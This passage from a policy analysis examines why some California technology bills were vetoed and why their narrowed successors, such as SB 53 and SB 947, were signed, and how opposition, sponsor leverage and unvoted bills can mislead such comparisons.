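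Four bills also became law over the objections of their main opponents, about as many as failed. Each had something that made opposition less effective. AB 2273 protected children and had a British precedent. The Delete Act applied to an obscure industry. AB 566 and SB 947 were cut-down versions of bills that Newsom had already considered.

Business opposition is still a useful warning sign of a veto. Mithani names organized business opponents for all five technology bills that Newsom vetoed in 2025. One of these, SB 11, would have extended impersonation laws to deepfakes. Its supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Common Sense Media and the state's district attorneys, a broader alliance than most sponsors can assemble, but advertisers and the Chamber of Commerce objected to its penalties. Newsom thought its warning-label requirement would burden companies and expose them to too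 much liability.

Company support can help a bill that might otherwise have faced trouble. AB 1043, which Newsom signed in 2025, makes app stores ask for users' ages and pass an age category to apps. Google and Meta backed its approach, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The companies had fought harder against other rules meant to protect children, especially those that let families sue.

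The opponents' position was a better guide to the outcome than the size of the supporting coalition or the vote count. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its union and Hollywood supporters, and Brown vetoed the 2011 search bill despite a unanimous Assembly vote.

### Five bills that came back

Matched pairs hold more constant than the full table does, since the subject, the governor and usually the sponsor stay the same.

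| Failed bill and successor | What stayed the same | What changed in the text | What changed around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1434 (2012), SB 178 (2015) | Leno, the ACLU and EFF, Brown | Wider coverage, with concessions to police | Supreme Court ruling, Snowden's disclosures, police groups neutral |
| SB 1047 (2024), SB 53 (2025) | Wiener, two sponsors, Newsom, trade group opposition | No new liability, audits or shutdown duty | Expert report, Anthropic's endorsement, new evidence of risk |
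| AB 3048 (2024), AB 566 (2025) | Legislative author, privacy agency, Newsom, Chamber opposition | Phone operating systems left out | Little that is visible |
| AB 1064 (2025), SB 1119 (2026) | Newsom, Common Sense Media's support | Reasonable precautions instead of a ban, plus age checks and audits | Ballot fight, more lawsuits, OpenAI's position |
| SB 7 (2025), SB 947 (2026) | McNerney, the labor federation, Newsom, business opposition | Fewer decisions covered and fewer notices | Unions' threat, Trump's agreement with AI companies |

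The two bills on the privacy setting come closest to a controlled comparison. Assembly member Josh Lowenthal carried both for the privacy agency. Newsom vetoed the first in 2024, objecting in his veto message to a mandate on the developers of operating systems. He noted that no major phone system offered an opt-out signal, whereas most browsers either had one or let users add it. Lowenthal left phone systems out of the next year's bill, and Newsom signed it. The sponsor had no new leverage and the opponents did not withdraw, so the change in the text is the most likely reason he signed the second bill.

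The workplace bills changed in a similar way. SB 7 would have made employers disclose any use of an automated system in employment decisions such as reprimands and promotions. Mithani reported that Newsom called it overbroad and did not want to legislate on matters that the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations might address. Chambers of commerce had complained that it would burden small businesses. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes SB 7 as an earlier version of SB 947, which it co-sponsored with the Teamsters.

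SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report, explains that an employer may not rely on an automated system alone for these decisions. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the result with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The worker must get a written notice that describes the data used and names a person who can explain the decision. SB 7 would also have required a company to disclose that it uses software to rank employees for promotion, a use SB 947 does not cover.

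In four of the five pairs, the later bill answered an objection the governor raised when he vetoed the earlier one. SB 53 only partly fits, because it did not address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. A veto message therefore seems a fairly good guide to what a sponsor should change, though not to all the reasons for the veto.

The five pairs include only cases where the second attempt worked, so they are not good evidence that persistence helps sponsors. Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before, according to CalMatters. Nobody has published the number of vetoed bills that legislators sent back to him in some form, so the success rate is unknown.

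### Why the comparison can mislead

Narrower text is the main alternative to sponsor type, leverage and coalition as an explanation. It fits AB 566 and SB 947 at least as well as a change in any of those three, and it fits SB 53 better. It is not a general rule, though, because SB 178 and the Delete Act both went further than the failed bills before them.

Some of these factors can cause others. A ballot threat can make opponents neutral, and those opponents can ask for narrower text in exchange for their neutrality. Counting all three as separate advantages for AB 375 would therefore count one threat three times. Separating their effects would require cases that differ in only one factor, and AB 3048 and AB 566 are the only pair that comes close.

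Forgotten bills are a larger problem. LAist's *California Lawmakers Keep Killing Bills By Not Voting On Them* reported that at least 15 bills died in 2023 because legislators declined to vote, and at least 12 more had died that way by the middle of 2024. One of the 2024 bills would have stopped utilities from charging customers for political lobbying. It needed ten votes in an 18-member committee, and six Democrats did not vote. When a bill dies this way, its sponsor gets no veto message explaining what went wrong, and few reporters write about it.

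These missing bills could change the results in either direction. If most had no leverage and faced united opposition, both factors matter more than the table suggests. If many had neutral opponents and died anyway because of cost or lack of interest, neutrality matters less.

A bill that fails quietly may still pass later. SB 813, the bill on voluntary AI audits backed by the nonprofit Fathom, did not reach Newsom in 2025 but became law in 2026. An early version would have given developers that passed an audit a defense against some lawsuits, whereas the final law only lets a court consider the audit. SB 813 passed without a ballot measure behind it or the public campaigning of SB 1047.

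A bill that becomes law can still be a defeat for its backers. SB 57 began in 2025 as a bill to protect electricity customers from higher rates caused by data centers. After heavy lobbying by the data center industry, legislators reduced it to a study of the issue, and Newsom signed that version. A table of outcomes would list it as a win for its backers. The backers of AB 375 and SB 53 also gave up a good deal before the bills passed, so a sponsor's success depends partly on whether the law is compared with its first draft or with having no law.

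Governor Newsom also decided ten of the 16 bills, signing six and vetoing four, and 2026 was his last scheduled session. Patterns such as his willingness to sign a bill that met an earlier objection may reflect his habits more than how California's government works.

Finally, hindsight may affect how the cases are categorized. The expert report that helped SB 53 looks like leverage because Newsom signed the bill. If he had vetoed it, the report might look like a way of postponing a decision. This is less of a problem for the ballot threats of 2003 and 2018, because the number of signatures and the deadline were known before the outcome. The table also leaves out bills that technology companies sponsored, so it cannot show whether advocacy groups do better or worse than those companies.
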